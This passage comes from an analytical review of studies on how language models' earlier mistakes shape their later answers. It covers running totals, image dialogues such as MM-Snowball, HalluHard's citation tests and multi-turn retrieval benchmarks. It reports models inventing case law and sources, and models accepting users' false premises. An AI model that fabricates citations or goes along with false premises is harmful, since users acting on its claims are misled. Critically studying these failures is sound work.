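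The models in *Pigeonholing* mostly repeated an earlier answer, whereas the models Sinha and colleagues tested made new mistakes about words they had not been asked about before, or had been asked about when the total was different. A user who keeps pasting in the same error message will suffer from repetition, while someone who asks a support assistant a series of different questions has more reason to worry about new mistakes.

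The Gemini result doesn't directly contradict the Qwen3 one. The task was different, the thinking had a fairly low limit, and Nam and colleagues did not run Gemini without thinking, where it might have done even worse. But the result shows that wrong answers in its history can still mislead a model that thinks before answering.

Training can make models less susceptible to earlier errors. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions whose histories already contained wrong answers, so a model had to ignore them to earn its reward. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% after mistakes by the assistant and by 60% after mistakes by the user. The benefit varied by model. With three wrong answers in the history, Gemma-2-2B's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 4% to 34%, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 17% to 18%, still worse than guessing.

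The training also did not reliably help models correct themselves over several real attempts. It teaches a model to ignore the bad history, which is enough if the model can already solve the problem. A model whose earlier attempts failed because the problem was too hard also needs a better approach.

### One word changed

A single answer can also affect how a model answers a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked models two questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" He wrote the first answer for them, yes in one conversation and no in the other, and measured how the odds of a yes to the second question changed. The conversations were otherwise identical, so only that word could have caused the difference.

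Armstrong did this with 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first answer shifted the second in all of them, though not always towards the same word, because a yes to one question can make a no to another more likely. He also found that an answer leaves a trace in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Much of this trace took the same form whatever the topic, and removing that common part left at most 17% of the effect.

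Armstrong's result supports the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues proposed for snowballing, in which a model's later statements adjust to fit its earlier ones. But his models mostly answered as if they were people taking an opinion survey. Such questions often have no right answer, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily an error. He also switched off thinking in the Qwen3 models that offer it, so his results don't show whether thinking would weaken the effect.

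### Reasoning that defends a first mistake

Reasoning can correct a model's mistake, but it also gives the model more room to justify it. *TuringSpace* (2026) follows the written reasoning of open-weight models as they work from screenshots of interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. A misreading of the picture at the start usually carried through to the final answer, and in some cases the model worked out a correct solution and then went back to its first idea. Fabricated observations rose from 58% among the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts to 85% among the longest quarter. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the fabrications, since difficult puzzles may lead to both.

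Other experiments found more recovery. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took questions a model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, and made it continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer in about 28% of cases, corrected the mistake in 27%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake in 45%. These figures depend on the scoring, because a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports correct final answers after corrupted reasoning, especially from larger models.

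How much thinking helps seems to depend on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from their failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often.

A long conversation may itself reduce the benefit. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added extra text to the input of two models, which then reasoned more briefly and checked their work less. Inserting the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered some of the lost accuracy, but this helped more without the extra text. Huang and colleagues used real conversations to study context pollution in four models, three of which were open reasoning models. Their examples show that such models can carry errors from one turn to another, but the team doesn't report how often this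 happens.

### Stated confidence

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted that a model would become more certain of a claim each time it returned to it, which would give users extra reason to worry about long conversations. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a question, followed by four requests that added no information, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" He then compared each model's stated confidence in the fifth turn with its stated confidence in the first.

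The models' confidence mostly did not rise as predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's fell by 0.032, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007 and Gemini's by 0.001, both small enough to be chance. Each model answered only 15 questions in this part of the study, five each of factual, technical and open-ended. Almost all of Claude's fall came from the open-ended questions, on which its confidence dropped from about 0.87 to 0.78. No model's confidence changed on the factual questions, but it had started at 0.98 or higher and had almost no room to rise.

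Harshavardhan draws a stronger conclusion from the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. He argues that building on earlier answers prevents an improvement that would otherwise happen, because the gap shrank when he asked the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations. For Gemini, it fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. But a fresh conversation contains nothing from the one before, so the model had no way to improve between them. A problem with the scoring seems a more likely explanation for the drop, especially as the study marked replies to open-ended questions as right or wrong even though those questions had no single correct answer.

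The study therefore provides little evidence that models grow more confident as a conversation goes on. But if a model's stated confidence is 98% in both the first and fifth turns, users can't tell from that figure whether its answers have gone beyond the evidence in the meantime.

### From sums to documents

The best of these experiments show that a model's earlier answers can change its later ones while the evidence and the question stay the same. The proposed explanation, that a model continues the pattern of its history, doesn't depend on numbers, so it should also apply to claims about a warranty. GPT-4's invented flights show that this can happen even when a list of facts is available to the model.

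Other features of these tasks make it hard to predict what would happen with a document. The dictionary in the running-total task contains every word the user sends, so the model never has to abstain, whereas it often would with a short product sheet. None of these experiments tested whether a history full of invented answers makes a model less willing to abstain. This seems likely, since the model could continue the pattern of always answering.

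False claims about a document can also lead to other false claims in a way that wrong totals don't. Writing 9 when the total is 7 gives a model no reason to misread the value of "bread", but the guess about the battery warranty led directly to the promise of a free replacement. Snowballing could therefore be stronger with documents than with sums. The experiments don't show how the customer contributes to snowballing, because the researchers fixed the user's messages in advance.

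The histories in these experiments were often far worse than real ones. Some contained 99 wrong totals in a row or the same wrong answer ten times. An assistant that has made one bad guess among a dozen good answers has a much milder history, but we can't assume the effect is proportionally smaller. In *Pigeonholing*, a single wrong answer did substantial harm, but only to small models that were then asked the same question again.

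Whether thinking would help depends partly on the document. A thinking model could reread five facts about a speaker and find nothing about what the warranty covers. That is much harder with several hundred pages of court documents. One passage can confirm a claim, but the model has to consider all the documents to establish that something is missing from them. Relying on its earlier answer may be easier.

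A direct test would be simple to build. A researcher could give a model the speaker's product sheet and write two versions of its second answer, one saying that the warranty covers the battery and the other saying that the sheet doesn't specify this. The researcher would then ask in both conversations what a new battery costs after 20 months and how much the speaker weighs. If the model promised a free battery more often after the first version, that would show snowballing. If it also got the speaker's weight wrong more often, that would show self-conditioning. Running both versions with thinking on and off would show whether the Qwen3 result holds for facts in a document.

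## Six questions about one unchanging picture

Researchers have already run a similar test with photographs instead of product sheets. The photograph is the grounding set, and like the five facts about the speaker, it doesn't change.

### One false description

*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMHalSnowball, a test built from 4,973 two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the assistant describes a photograph in detail and gets something wrong. ChatGPT wrote these descriptions, so the mistakes are not the tested models' own. In the second turn, the user asks a neutral question related to the mistake. For example, if the assistant described a boy's blue trousers as red, the user might ask what colour they are.

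The team then varied the first turn while keeping the photograph and the question the same. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023:

| First turn | Correct answers to the question |
|---|---|
| None, only the question | 71.24% |
| A true description | 89.28% |
| An exchange unrelated to the photograph | 65.35% |
| A false description | 14.96% |

LLaVA's score fell by 6 percentage points after the unrelated exchange and by 56 after the false description, so most of the larger drop came from the falsehood rather than from having an earlier turn in the input. Of the questions that LLaVA got right on its own, it answered 78% with the planted mistake after the false description.

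The true description raised accuracy by 18 points, so relying on text about a picture does harm only when the text is wrong. *MultiVerse* (2025), another benchmark of conversations about images, likewise found that smaller and weaker models did significantly better with the full conversation history.

GPT-4V, a much stronger model at the time, fell only from 60% to 52%. It refused about 12% of the questions when it received each one alone, so the harm may have been greater than these figures suggest. Newer models have long since replaced all the models in the study.

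In a smaller preliminary study, the models made the mistakes themselves. GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 described photographs, and whenever a model invented a detail, the researchers asked it about that detail, once in the same conversation and once separately. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when asked separately. In the conversation, more than 59% of the answers to these questions agreed with the invented detail. This is good evidence of snowballing, although the researchers chose the questions after seeing where the models had gone wrong.

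### From a dog to an imaginary cat

Two turns are too few to show a long decline. *MM-Snowball*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the conversation to six turns. It contains 4,992 dialogues, and the researchers drew 2,000 of them at random for testing. To write each dialogue, they had a language model list the objects in a photograph, along with their attributes and relationships. They then replaced one item with a plausible false one, such as a leopard for a cheetah or orange for red.

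Suppose, as an invented example, that the photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a blue sofa. The user first asks which animal is on the sofa, and then what colour the sofa is. In turn 3, the user asks why the cat beside the dog is awake. The right answer is that there is no cat. In turn 4, the user asks what colour "it" is, meaning the cat. In turn 5, the user asks whether the cat is likely to disturb the dog, since it is awake. In turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the picture again and asks which animals are on the sofa.

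GPT-5 judged whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. Its verdicts agreed well with those of three human experts (correlation above 0.85). GPT-5 was also one of the eleven models tested, so it may have favoured its own answers, but it did not rank first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
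|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |

LLaVA accepted nearly every false premise. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected the premise in 57% of dialogues at turn 3 but was right in only 9% at turn 5, so in at least 47% of dialogues it got turn 3 right and turn 5 wrong. For example, it could answer that there was no cat when the user first mentioned one, and later discuss the cat's effect on the dog. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, falling from 51% to 11%.

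Kimi K2.5 was as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1, and Seed-1.6 fell only from 66% to 63%. A long decline in accuracy is therefore not inevitable, even in conversations designed to cause one.

### Looking again

Accuracy rose at turn 6 in all eleven models, and sharply in some. Qwen3-VL-32B went from 9% to 69%. *MM-Snowball* takes this as a sign that the models still had the visual evidence but the misleading conversation had outweighed it.

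The models that failed at turn 5 probably could have used the picture but followed the conversation instead. The picture was in the input at every turn, and most models could answer questions about it at turn 6, when the conversation was even longer. If the amount of text had made them unable to use the picture, they would have kept failing then.

The request to look again may not have caused the recovery, because the question changed as well. Nine of the eleven models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1, when there was no history to mislead them, so the final questions may be easier. According to the appendix, the request also imitates what users write when they are unhappy with an answer, so a model might take back its last claim because the user sounds doubtful, whatever the picture shows. Making the same request after a dialogue without any falsehoods would show how often models also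 take back true claims.

Zhong and colleagues kept the question the same and added a similar request, "Please answer the question based on the given image", after the false description. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 15% to 13%, whereas at turn 6 of *MM-Snowball* it had risen from 0.5% to 33%. The requests and the photographs differed, but the contrast suggests that the new question accounts for a good part of LLaVA's recovery. It is unknown whether the same holds for GPT-5 or Kimi.

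### Failures in the same dialogues

Accuracy at each turn doesn't show whether a model fails a little in every dialogue or completely in some of them. *MM-Snowball* therefore also reports a Snowballing Resistance Score, the percentage of dialogues in which a model answers all of turns 3, 4 and 5 correctly. LLaVA scores 0, Qwen3-VL-32B 4.15, GPT-5 23.25, Kimi K2.5 36.95 and Seed-1.6 41.70.

If GPT-5's successes at the three turns were independent of each other, we could predict its score by multiplying its accuracies:

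0.4670 × 0.5185 × 0.4935 = 0.12

It would get through 12% of dialogues without a mistake, but the actual figure is about twice that. The same calculation predicts 24% for Kimi and 28% for Seed-1.6, also well below their scores. The mistakes are therefore spread unevenly, with several in some dialogues and none in others.

Compounding would produce this pattern. Suppose all dialogues are equally hard, and GPT-5 gets turn 4 right just over 70% of the time after rejecting the cat at turn 3, but only about 35% of the time after accepting it. Its accuracy at turn 4 would then be 52%, as observed. If it also got turn 5 right just over 70% of the time after two correct answers, it would complete about 23% of dialogues without a mistake.

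Uneven difficulty would also produce this pattern, as it did with the product sheets. Some questions are easier than others, since an elephant on the sofa is easier to rule out than a second cushion. Suppose GPT-5 has a 77% chance of success at each of the three turns in half of the dialogues and a 22% chance in the other half, and its earlier answers have no effect. It would average 49.5% per turn, very close to its real average, and would again complete about 23% of dialogues without a mistake, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

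### Whose answers are in the history

A model's own mistakes can compound only if they enter the conversation, and *MM-Snowball* never states, even in its appendix, whether they do. The dataset stores two scripted answers for each turn, one correct and one false, and either could have served as the assistant's earlier reply. One passage mentions models treating "generated history" as true, which suggests that they saw their own answers, but that passage describes the general problem, not the test procedure.

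The results do make it unlikely that the history contained the correct scripted answers. If it had, the assistant would already have said at turn 3 that there was no cat. LLaVA, which scored 89% after a true description in the earlier study, would surely have done better than 0.6% at turn 4.

That leaves the model's own answers or the false scripted ones. If the models saw false scripted answers, their own mistakes could not have influenced later turns, and uneven difficulty would have to explain the clustering. The fall in accuracy would then show how easily planted errors mislead a model, as in MMHalSnowball. If the models saw their own answers, feedback from their earlier mistakes could have contributed. But in that case, Qwen3-VL-32B often gave a correct denial at turn 3 and then failed to stand by it at turn 5. This is neither snowballing nor self-conditioning, because there was no error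 at turn 3 to build on.

### What the user adds

The user's questions could explain much of the decline even if the conversation history had no effect. A model can answer turn 1 by naming an animal, but at turns 3 to 5 it has to contradict the user. *MM-Snowball* measures "visual fading" as the loss of accuracy between turns 1 and 5, divided by the accuracy at turn 1, which is 27% for GPT-5. But the questions at those two turns are of different kinds, so a model that never contradicts users would score badly even if it perceived the picture accurately throughout.

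Accuracy had already fallen by 19 to 30 points at turn 2, before the user mentioned anything like the cat. *MM-Snowball* attributes this to the short history. That seems doubtful, because an unrelated exchange lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 6 points in the earlier study, and here it fell by 30. The questions in turn 2 are about finer details and spatial relations, which are harder to get right than the name of an object, and the answers are more likely to differ from the reference answer under a strict comparison. Misleading premises may be another reason, since the appendix mentions them in turns 1 and 2 as well, though the main text describes both turns as questions about what is really in the picture.

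The researchers also removed either turn 1 or turn 2 at random and report, without giving figures, that the pattern shifted earlier in the dialogue but otherwise stayed the same. They conclude that snowballing does not depend on when the attack comes. The result equally supports the idea that the question with the false premise causes the drop, since the drop moves when the question moves.

Repeating the same false premise is a fairer test of the conversation history's effect. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,080 photographs and 20 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. The user describes an object correctly for three turns, then makes the same mistake for seven, such as calling a train a bus. Some models corrected the user about equally often across the seven false turns. Others did so noticeably less after the first, even though the premise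 was no harder to spot. The history could well have caused that decline, but the seven questions also differed in other ways.

How often the models objected depended heavily on the type of mistake. On average they corrected 56% of false identities, 41% of false attributes such as colours, and only 15% of false locations. The gap between identities and attributes did not hold up with other wordings. The models objected to correct descriptions about 1% of the time.

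Ma and colleagues don't count a missing correction as an error. Someone who mistakes a train for a bus and asks how many windows it has can get a useful answer without being corrected, much as Bob can let Alice's remark about the martini pass. Turns 3 to 5 of *MM-Snowball* can't be answered usefully without a correction, because a question about a cat's colour has no useful answer when there is no cat. Leaving a false location uncorrected may be harmless in one answer but matter later, if the user asks which way to turn.

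Scripted questions also leave out the way people ordinarily react to what the model has just told them. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a second model, such as GPT-4o, to interview the models they tested. It chose each question based on the earlier answers and sometimes asked the tested model to clarify or confirm a claim. These interviews drew out more false claims than a request for a caption did, and the researchers report that models reinforced their earlier unsupported claims across turns. However, different models face different questions, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the conversation history from that of the interviewer.

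### A remedy and its results

*MM-Snowball* also proposes a two-part method to stop the decline, called Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification (CAVR). It needs no further training, but it changes the model's internal computation, so a user who can only send messages to a model cannot apply it.

The first part of CAVR runs while the model computes its next word. The model processes its input in a series of layers, and at each layer CAVR estimates how uncertain the model is about what to write. When the uncertainty passes a set threshold, CAVR mixes information from the picture back into the computation. The idea is that the picture's influence weakens in the later layers.

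The second part adjusts the scores that the model gives to each possible next word. CAVR computes these scores three times: from the picture, the history and the question; from the picture and the question without the history; and from the question alone. It then measures how far the last two predictions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. This number, τ, is high when the picture makes a real difference to the answer. The final scores are a weighted average:

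final scores = (1 − α) × scores with history + α × scores without history

The weight α is τ times a constant β, capped at 1. If β is 2 and τ is 0.3, the prediction that ignores the history gets 60% of the weight. When the picture has little bearing on the question, α is close to 0 and the model relies on the conversation as usual.

The paper's own table shows only small gains from CAVR at turns 5 and 6, although the paper claims that CAVR "significantly flattens the performance decay curve" and keeps the model faithful to the picture even in those turns. At turn 5, CAVR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 3.15% to 3.50%, or from 63 correct answers out of 2,000 to 70. That is about a third of a percentage point, and the model had lost 48 points since turn 1. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 10 correct answers to 13. At turn 6, the gains were 1 point for Qwen and 2 for LLaVA.

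CAVR scored higher than the six other methods from turn 3 onwards, but by tiny margins. A score near 3% from 2,000 dialogues has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The comparison is more precise than that because both versions of the model answered the same dialogues, but the paper includes no test of whether the gains exceed chance. The table also covers only these two models, both small and among the weakest of the eleven.

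The second part of CAVR comes almost unchanged from Zhong and colleagues, who called it Residual Visual Decoding. In their two-turn test, it raised LLaVA's accuracy after a false description from 15% to 33%. The model could still use the conversation, recalling a six-digit number from the history 92% of the time, compared with 93% without the method. In *MM-Snowball*, the same method left the same model at 0.50% at turn 5.

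The likely reason is that the falsehood appears in different places in the two tests. In the two-turn test, only the history contained it, and the user's question was neutral, so a prediction made without the history was unaffected. In *MM-Snowball*, the user's current question often contains the falsehood, so a model that sees only the photograph and the question about why the cat is awake still has to contradict the user. At turn 4, ignoring the history could make matters worse, because "What colour is it?" would then seem to be about the dog, and the model would confidently answer "brown".

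## Citations in legal, medical and research conversations

*HalluHard*, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany released in February 2026, adds the tested models' own answers to the conversation history, so the mistakes there come from the models. The picture tests instead planted falsehoods in a description or in the user's questions.

Each conversation starts with one of 950 seed questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model has to decide whether the court can admit the witness's testimony about this. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers are well known, with more than 1,000 citations,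 and half are obscure, with 5 to 30.

A second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer.

The model receives no product sheet or photograph, so it has to rely on what it retained from training unless it can search the web. It cites its own evidence, and a claim counts as unsupported in this test if the cited source does not support it.

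### False sources and false accounts of real ones

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, like the *Varghese* decision that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz. It can also fail because a real source doesn't contain the claim. In an example from *HalluHard*, an answer cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that these questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation correctly identifies a real paper, but SimpleQA's creators wanted questions whose answers don't change over time.

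A false account of a real source is harder to catch than an invented source. A court clerk could find that *Varghese* was invented by searching the records for its name. Someone who looks up the SimpleQA paper will find it, and has to read it to discover the mistake.

The researchers therefore built an automatic judge that opens the sources. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. It searches the web, downloads pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. A statement that the model would need to check a source counts as an abstention.

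The judge rejects a claim if any detail of its citation is wrong or if the source supports only part of the claim. It rejected one citation for giving an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also rejected a claim that summarised a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck correctly but added sample questions for physics teachers that the book does not contain. A hallucination rate of 84% therefore includes some true claims with faulty citations and others that are mostly right, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the claims are false.

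Two people checked the judge's verdicts on about 120 claims from ten answers. The judge's verdicts matched their shared verdicts on 97% of the sources and 88% of the descriptions of those sources. This was close to how often the two people agreed with each other, which was 93.5% for sources and 92.5% for descriptions. On 100 legal claims, a third person agreed with the judge's verdicts on 94% of the sources and 86% of the descriptions.

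### What a web search repairs

The researchers ran some models both with and without web search. These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two strongest:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
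| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. In May 2026, the summary of findings on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still listed these two models with search as the strongest configurations. It gave both a hallucination rate of about 30%, which is too low for GPT-5.2.

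The averages combine two different measures. In programming, the judge fails a whole answer if it contains even one invention, such as a software package that doesn't exist. In the other three domains, the figures are percentages of individual claims. Comparing the domains separately is therefore safer. Search clearly helped both models with research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

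For the research questions, *HalluHard* also reports how often each kind of failure occurred. A claim with a false source also counts as a content failure, so subtracting the source failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that misdescribe a real source.

| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Real source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
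| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 45.2% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer nonexistent sources but misdescribed real ones in almost the same share of its claims. It misdescribed 48% of the real sources it cited with search, down from 64% without, but it also cited more of them, which offset the improvement. A reader who checks only that the sources exist would find GPT-5.2 much improved but still be misled by nearly half of its claims.

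The researchers point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model could therefore confirm through a search that a paper existed without seeing what was in it. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus's advantage may come partly from choosing sources it could read.

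### Evidence that can grow

A model with web search doesn't have fixed evidence, because each search can add pages to its input. If a lawyer asks about a precedent in turn 3, the model can look for it then. Without search, the model has the same knowledge from training in turn 3 as in turn 1, and its only new input is the conversation itself.

Much of the failure without search apparently came from a lack of evidence. Opus failed on 84% of its research claims without search and 30% with it, so it could often describe a source correctly when it could search for one. The models without search could have abstained, but the instruction to cite sources encouraged them to name one anyway.

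The comparison doesn't show whether errors build up faster when the evidence is fixed. The averages cover all three turns, and search could lower the error rate equally in each turn without slowing its growth. A model without search also differs from an assistant that can reread a document, because it works from memory and has no text to check its account against.

### Three turns and a rising error rate

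Hallucination rates in the legal, research and medical conversations rose over the three turns. *HalluHard* charts the rise and describes its direction in the text without giving numbers. According to a caption in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the rate rose with every turn in all the models tested.

The researchers attribute the rise to self-conditioning. As evidence, they counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. The share ranged from just under 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to just over 20% for GPT-5.2 without thinking. Together, the seven models counted gave 1,860 false references in the first turn and repeated 137 of them, or about 7%.

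Even the repeated citations don't show that earlier mistakes raised the error rate. Suppose a first answer cites 100 sources, 30 of them false, and the model repeats a tenth of them regardless of whether they exist. It then repeats seven real sources and three false ones, so 30% of the repeated sources are false, as before. Repetition raises the rate only if the model repeats a larger share of the false sources than of the real ones, and the researchers don't report how often real sources were repeated.

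However, the low figure doesn't rule out self-conditioning. The count covers only false sources. The models misdescribed real sources more often, and those errors could recur too. The count also excludes new errors that earlier ones made more likely. If inventing a paper in turn 1 made a model more likely to invent a different one in turn 3, the second invention wouldn't be counted because it isn't a repeat.

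Thinking had no consistent effect on how often the models repeated their false references. GPT-5 repeated 5% of them without thinking and 9% with it, while GPT-5.2's rate fell from 20% to 12.5%. In the running-total experiment, by contrast, thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes on the Qwen3 models.

*HalluHard* cites that experiment by Sinha and colleagues to support its explanation. But Sinha and colleagues changed the history while keeping the task the same. The models in *HalluHard* faced a new question in every turn, so the questions may have become harder.

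### What the follow-up questions ask for

According to the instructions for writing them, legal follow-up questions should be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A model can answer the question about the mechanic mostly from general rules of evidence. If the next question is about how particular courts have applied those rules, the model needs case names, dates and page numbers, all of which it can get wrong. A more detailed claim is also more likely to fail the strict judge, because it has more parts that the source must support.

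A separate experiment by the same team suggests that obscure details are especially risky. The researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about real but little-known works. For example, they asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", an invented paper, and asked for the identification number of a real paper with six citations. The models guessed more often about the obscure works than the invented ones, and abstained less. The researchers suggest that models learn a little about obscure works in training, enough to encourage an answer but not enough to get it right. If follow-up questions move from famous cases to obscure ones, the error rate could rise even when every earlier answer is correct.

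Follow-up questions can also carry the tested model's inventions forward. The language model that writes them must build on the earlier answers, but its instructions don't include checking whether a case exists. If the first answer cites an invented decision, the next question may be about the court's reasoning in it. The tested model must then retract the citation or invent the reasoning. If it invents the reasoning, the first error would have caused the second through the user's question, as it did when the customer asked how to claim for the speaker's battery. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

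Longer answers are a weaker explanation. HalluHard warns on its website that stronger reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination because it produces longer answers with more claims. An answer with more claims is more likely to contain a false one, but the rate is a percentage of claims, with at most five taken from each answer. Longer answers would therefore raise the rate only if the extra claims were less reliable than the rest.

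The legal results at different levels of reasoning don't suggest that making more claims raises the error rate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 1,267 claims for the judge to check and got 46.4% of them wrong. At the highest setting, it produced 1,477 and got 25.7% wrong. Opus went from 1,184 claims at its lowest setting to 1,454 at its highest, while its error rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. More reasoning may have offset the risk of making more claims, so these figures don't show whether that risk exists in later turns, where the amount of reasoning may not change.

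Researchers could separate the explanations by replacing the false citations in the first two answers with real ones and then asking the same third question. If the model still made as many mistakes, the question would be the more likely cause. If it made fewer, the false citations would have caused some of the original mistakes.

### Why programming went the other way

In the programming conversations, hallucination rates fell from turn to turn. The models and the number of turns were the same, and these histories also contained the models' earlier mistakes. If self-conditioning occurred here too, something else outweighed it.

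The researchers think the tasks became narrower. A typical conversation started with a request to build something and moved on to fixing one function or finding out why a database query was slow. One seed question was a request for five libraries (collections of ready-made code) in the programming language Scala that implement a "gossip protocol", a way for computers in a group to pass updates to one another. The request for five pushes a model that can name only three to invent two more. When the user later asks it to fix a function, the code is already in the conversation, so the model has less to invent.

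The scoring could account for part of the fall, because a single invention fails an answer and shorter answers have fewer chances to include one. If, for illustration, every call to a library function had a 3% chance of being an invention, independently of the others, an answer with 20 calls would fail 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰), and one with eight would fail 22% of the time (1 − 0.97⁸). The failure rate would fall by about half even though the model was no more accurate about any single call.

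Whether later answers get better or worse therefore depends heavily on what the user asks for. In legal follow-ups, users asked for more authorities, which the model had to find or remember, while in programming follow-ups they often asked it to work on material it already had, as the customer did when asking about the speaker's weight.

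## Conversations over a set of documents

Many companies use chat models to answer questions about their own documents, such as help pages, contracts or safety rules. They usually have too much text to send with every question, so a search program called a retriever picks out a few passages and the model answers from those. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It resembles the web search in *HalluHard*, except that the company chooses the documents and wants the answers to stay within them.

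### One search or many

A developer can run the search once and give the model the same passages as a fixed grounding set for the whole conversation. The model can reread them at every turn, but they lack the answers to some later questions, as the product sheet did.

Alternatively, the system can run a new search at every turn, so the model receives a different part of the same collection each time. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way, giving them the earlier messages, the new question and passages for that question, but not the passages behind earlier answers. An answer from turn 2 therefore stays in the input after the text that supported it is gone. In the speaker conversation, the model could still read at turn 5 that the warranty lasts two years and covers the battery, but without the sheet it couldn't tell which of those two claims was a guess.

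The user's latest message often makes a poor search query. In an example from Katsis and colleagues, a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?" That message doesn't name Apple, so a language model uses the conversation so far to rewrite it as a complete question about Apple's address. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that rewrites messages this way using the full conversation history.

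That history includes the assistant's own answers, so an invented detail can end up in the query. Suppose the assistant has guessed that the speaker's warranty covers the battery, and the customer asks, "How do I claim for that?" A good rewriter turns this into a question about claiming for the speaker's battery under its warranty. The retriever looks for passages with similar wording and may return the battery terms of a different speaker, giving the model a real document that seems to confirm its guess. The search could also help correct the guess if it returned the right warranty page and that page excluded batteries.

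Katsis and colleagues couldn't observe either outcome, because people had corrected the answers in their conversations. But they found that including more history made searches worse. Queries made from the full conversation, or even a few turns of it, often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. Using only the user's last message worked better, and using a rewritten version of it worked best. With their best retriever, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages among the first five results from 49% to 52%.

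### Later turns with corrected answers

*MTRAG* contains 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 turns. Thirteen annotators wrote them by chatting with a working assistant about four collections (Wikipedia pages, posts from a financial forum, American government websites and a cloud company's technical documentation). After each question, they corrected the choice of passages and then the assistant's answer, which they changed in 92% of turns. Each turn became a separate task, 842 in all, in which a model receives the conversation up to that point and has to answer the next question.

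Among questions with an answer in the documents, the retriever found 89% of the relevant passages at the first turn but only 47% at later turns, even with rewriting. References to earlier turns explain little of this drop, because the figure was 48% for later questions that made sense on their own and 42% for those that didn't. The drop is more likely due to how the annotators worked. They started from prepared questions, some of which came from particular documents, and were then told to move on to other passages.

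The models also answered later questions less well than first ones. Katsis and colleagues tested nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all since superseded. Almost every model scored lower on later questions even when the researchers supplied the right passages instead of using search.

The models' own mistakes can't explain this, because the histories contained answers that people had checked. Later questions may be harder, as they may have been in *HalluHard*, or the longer input may have made them harder to answer.

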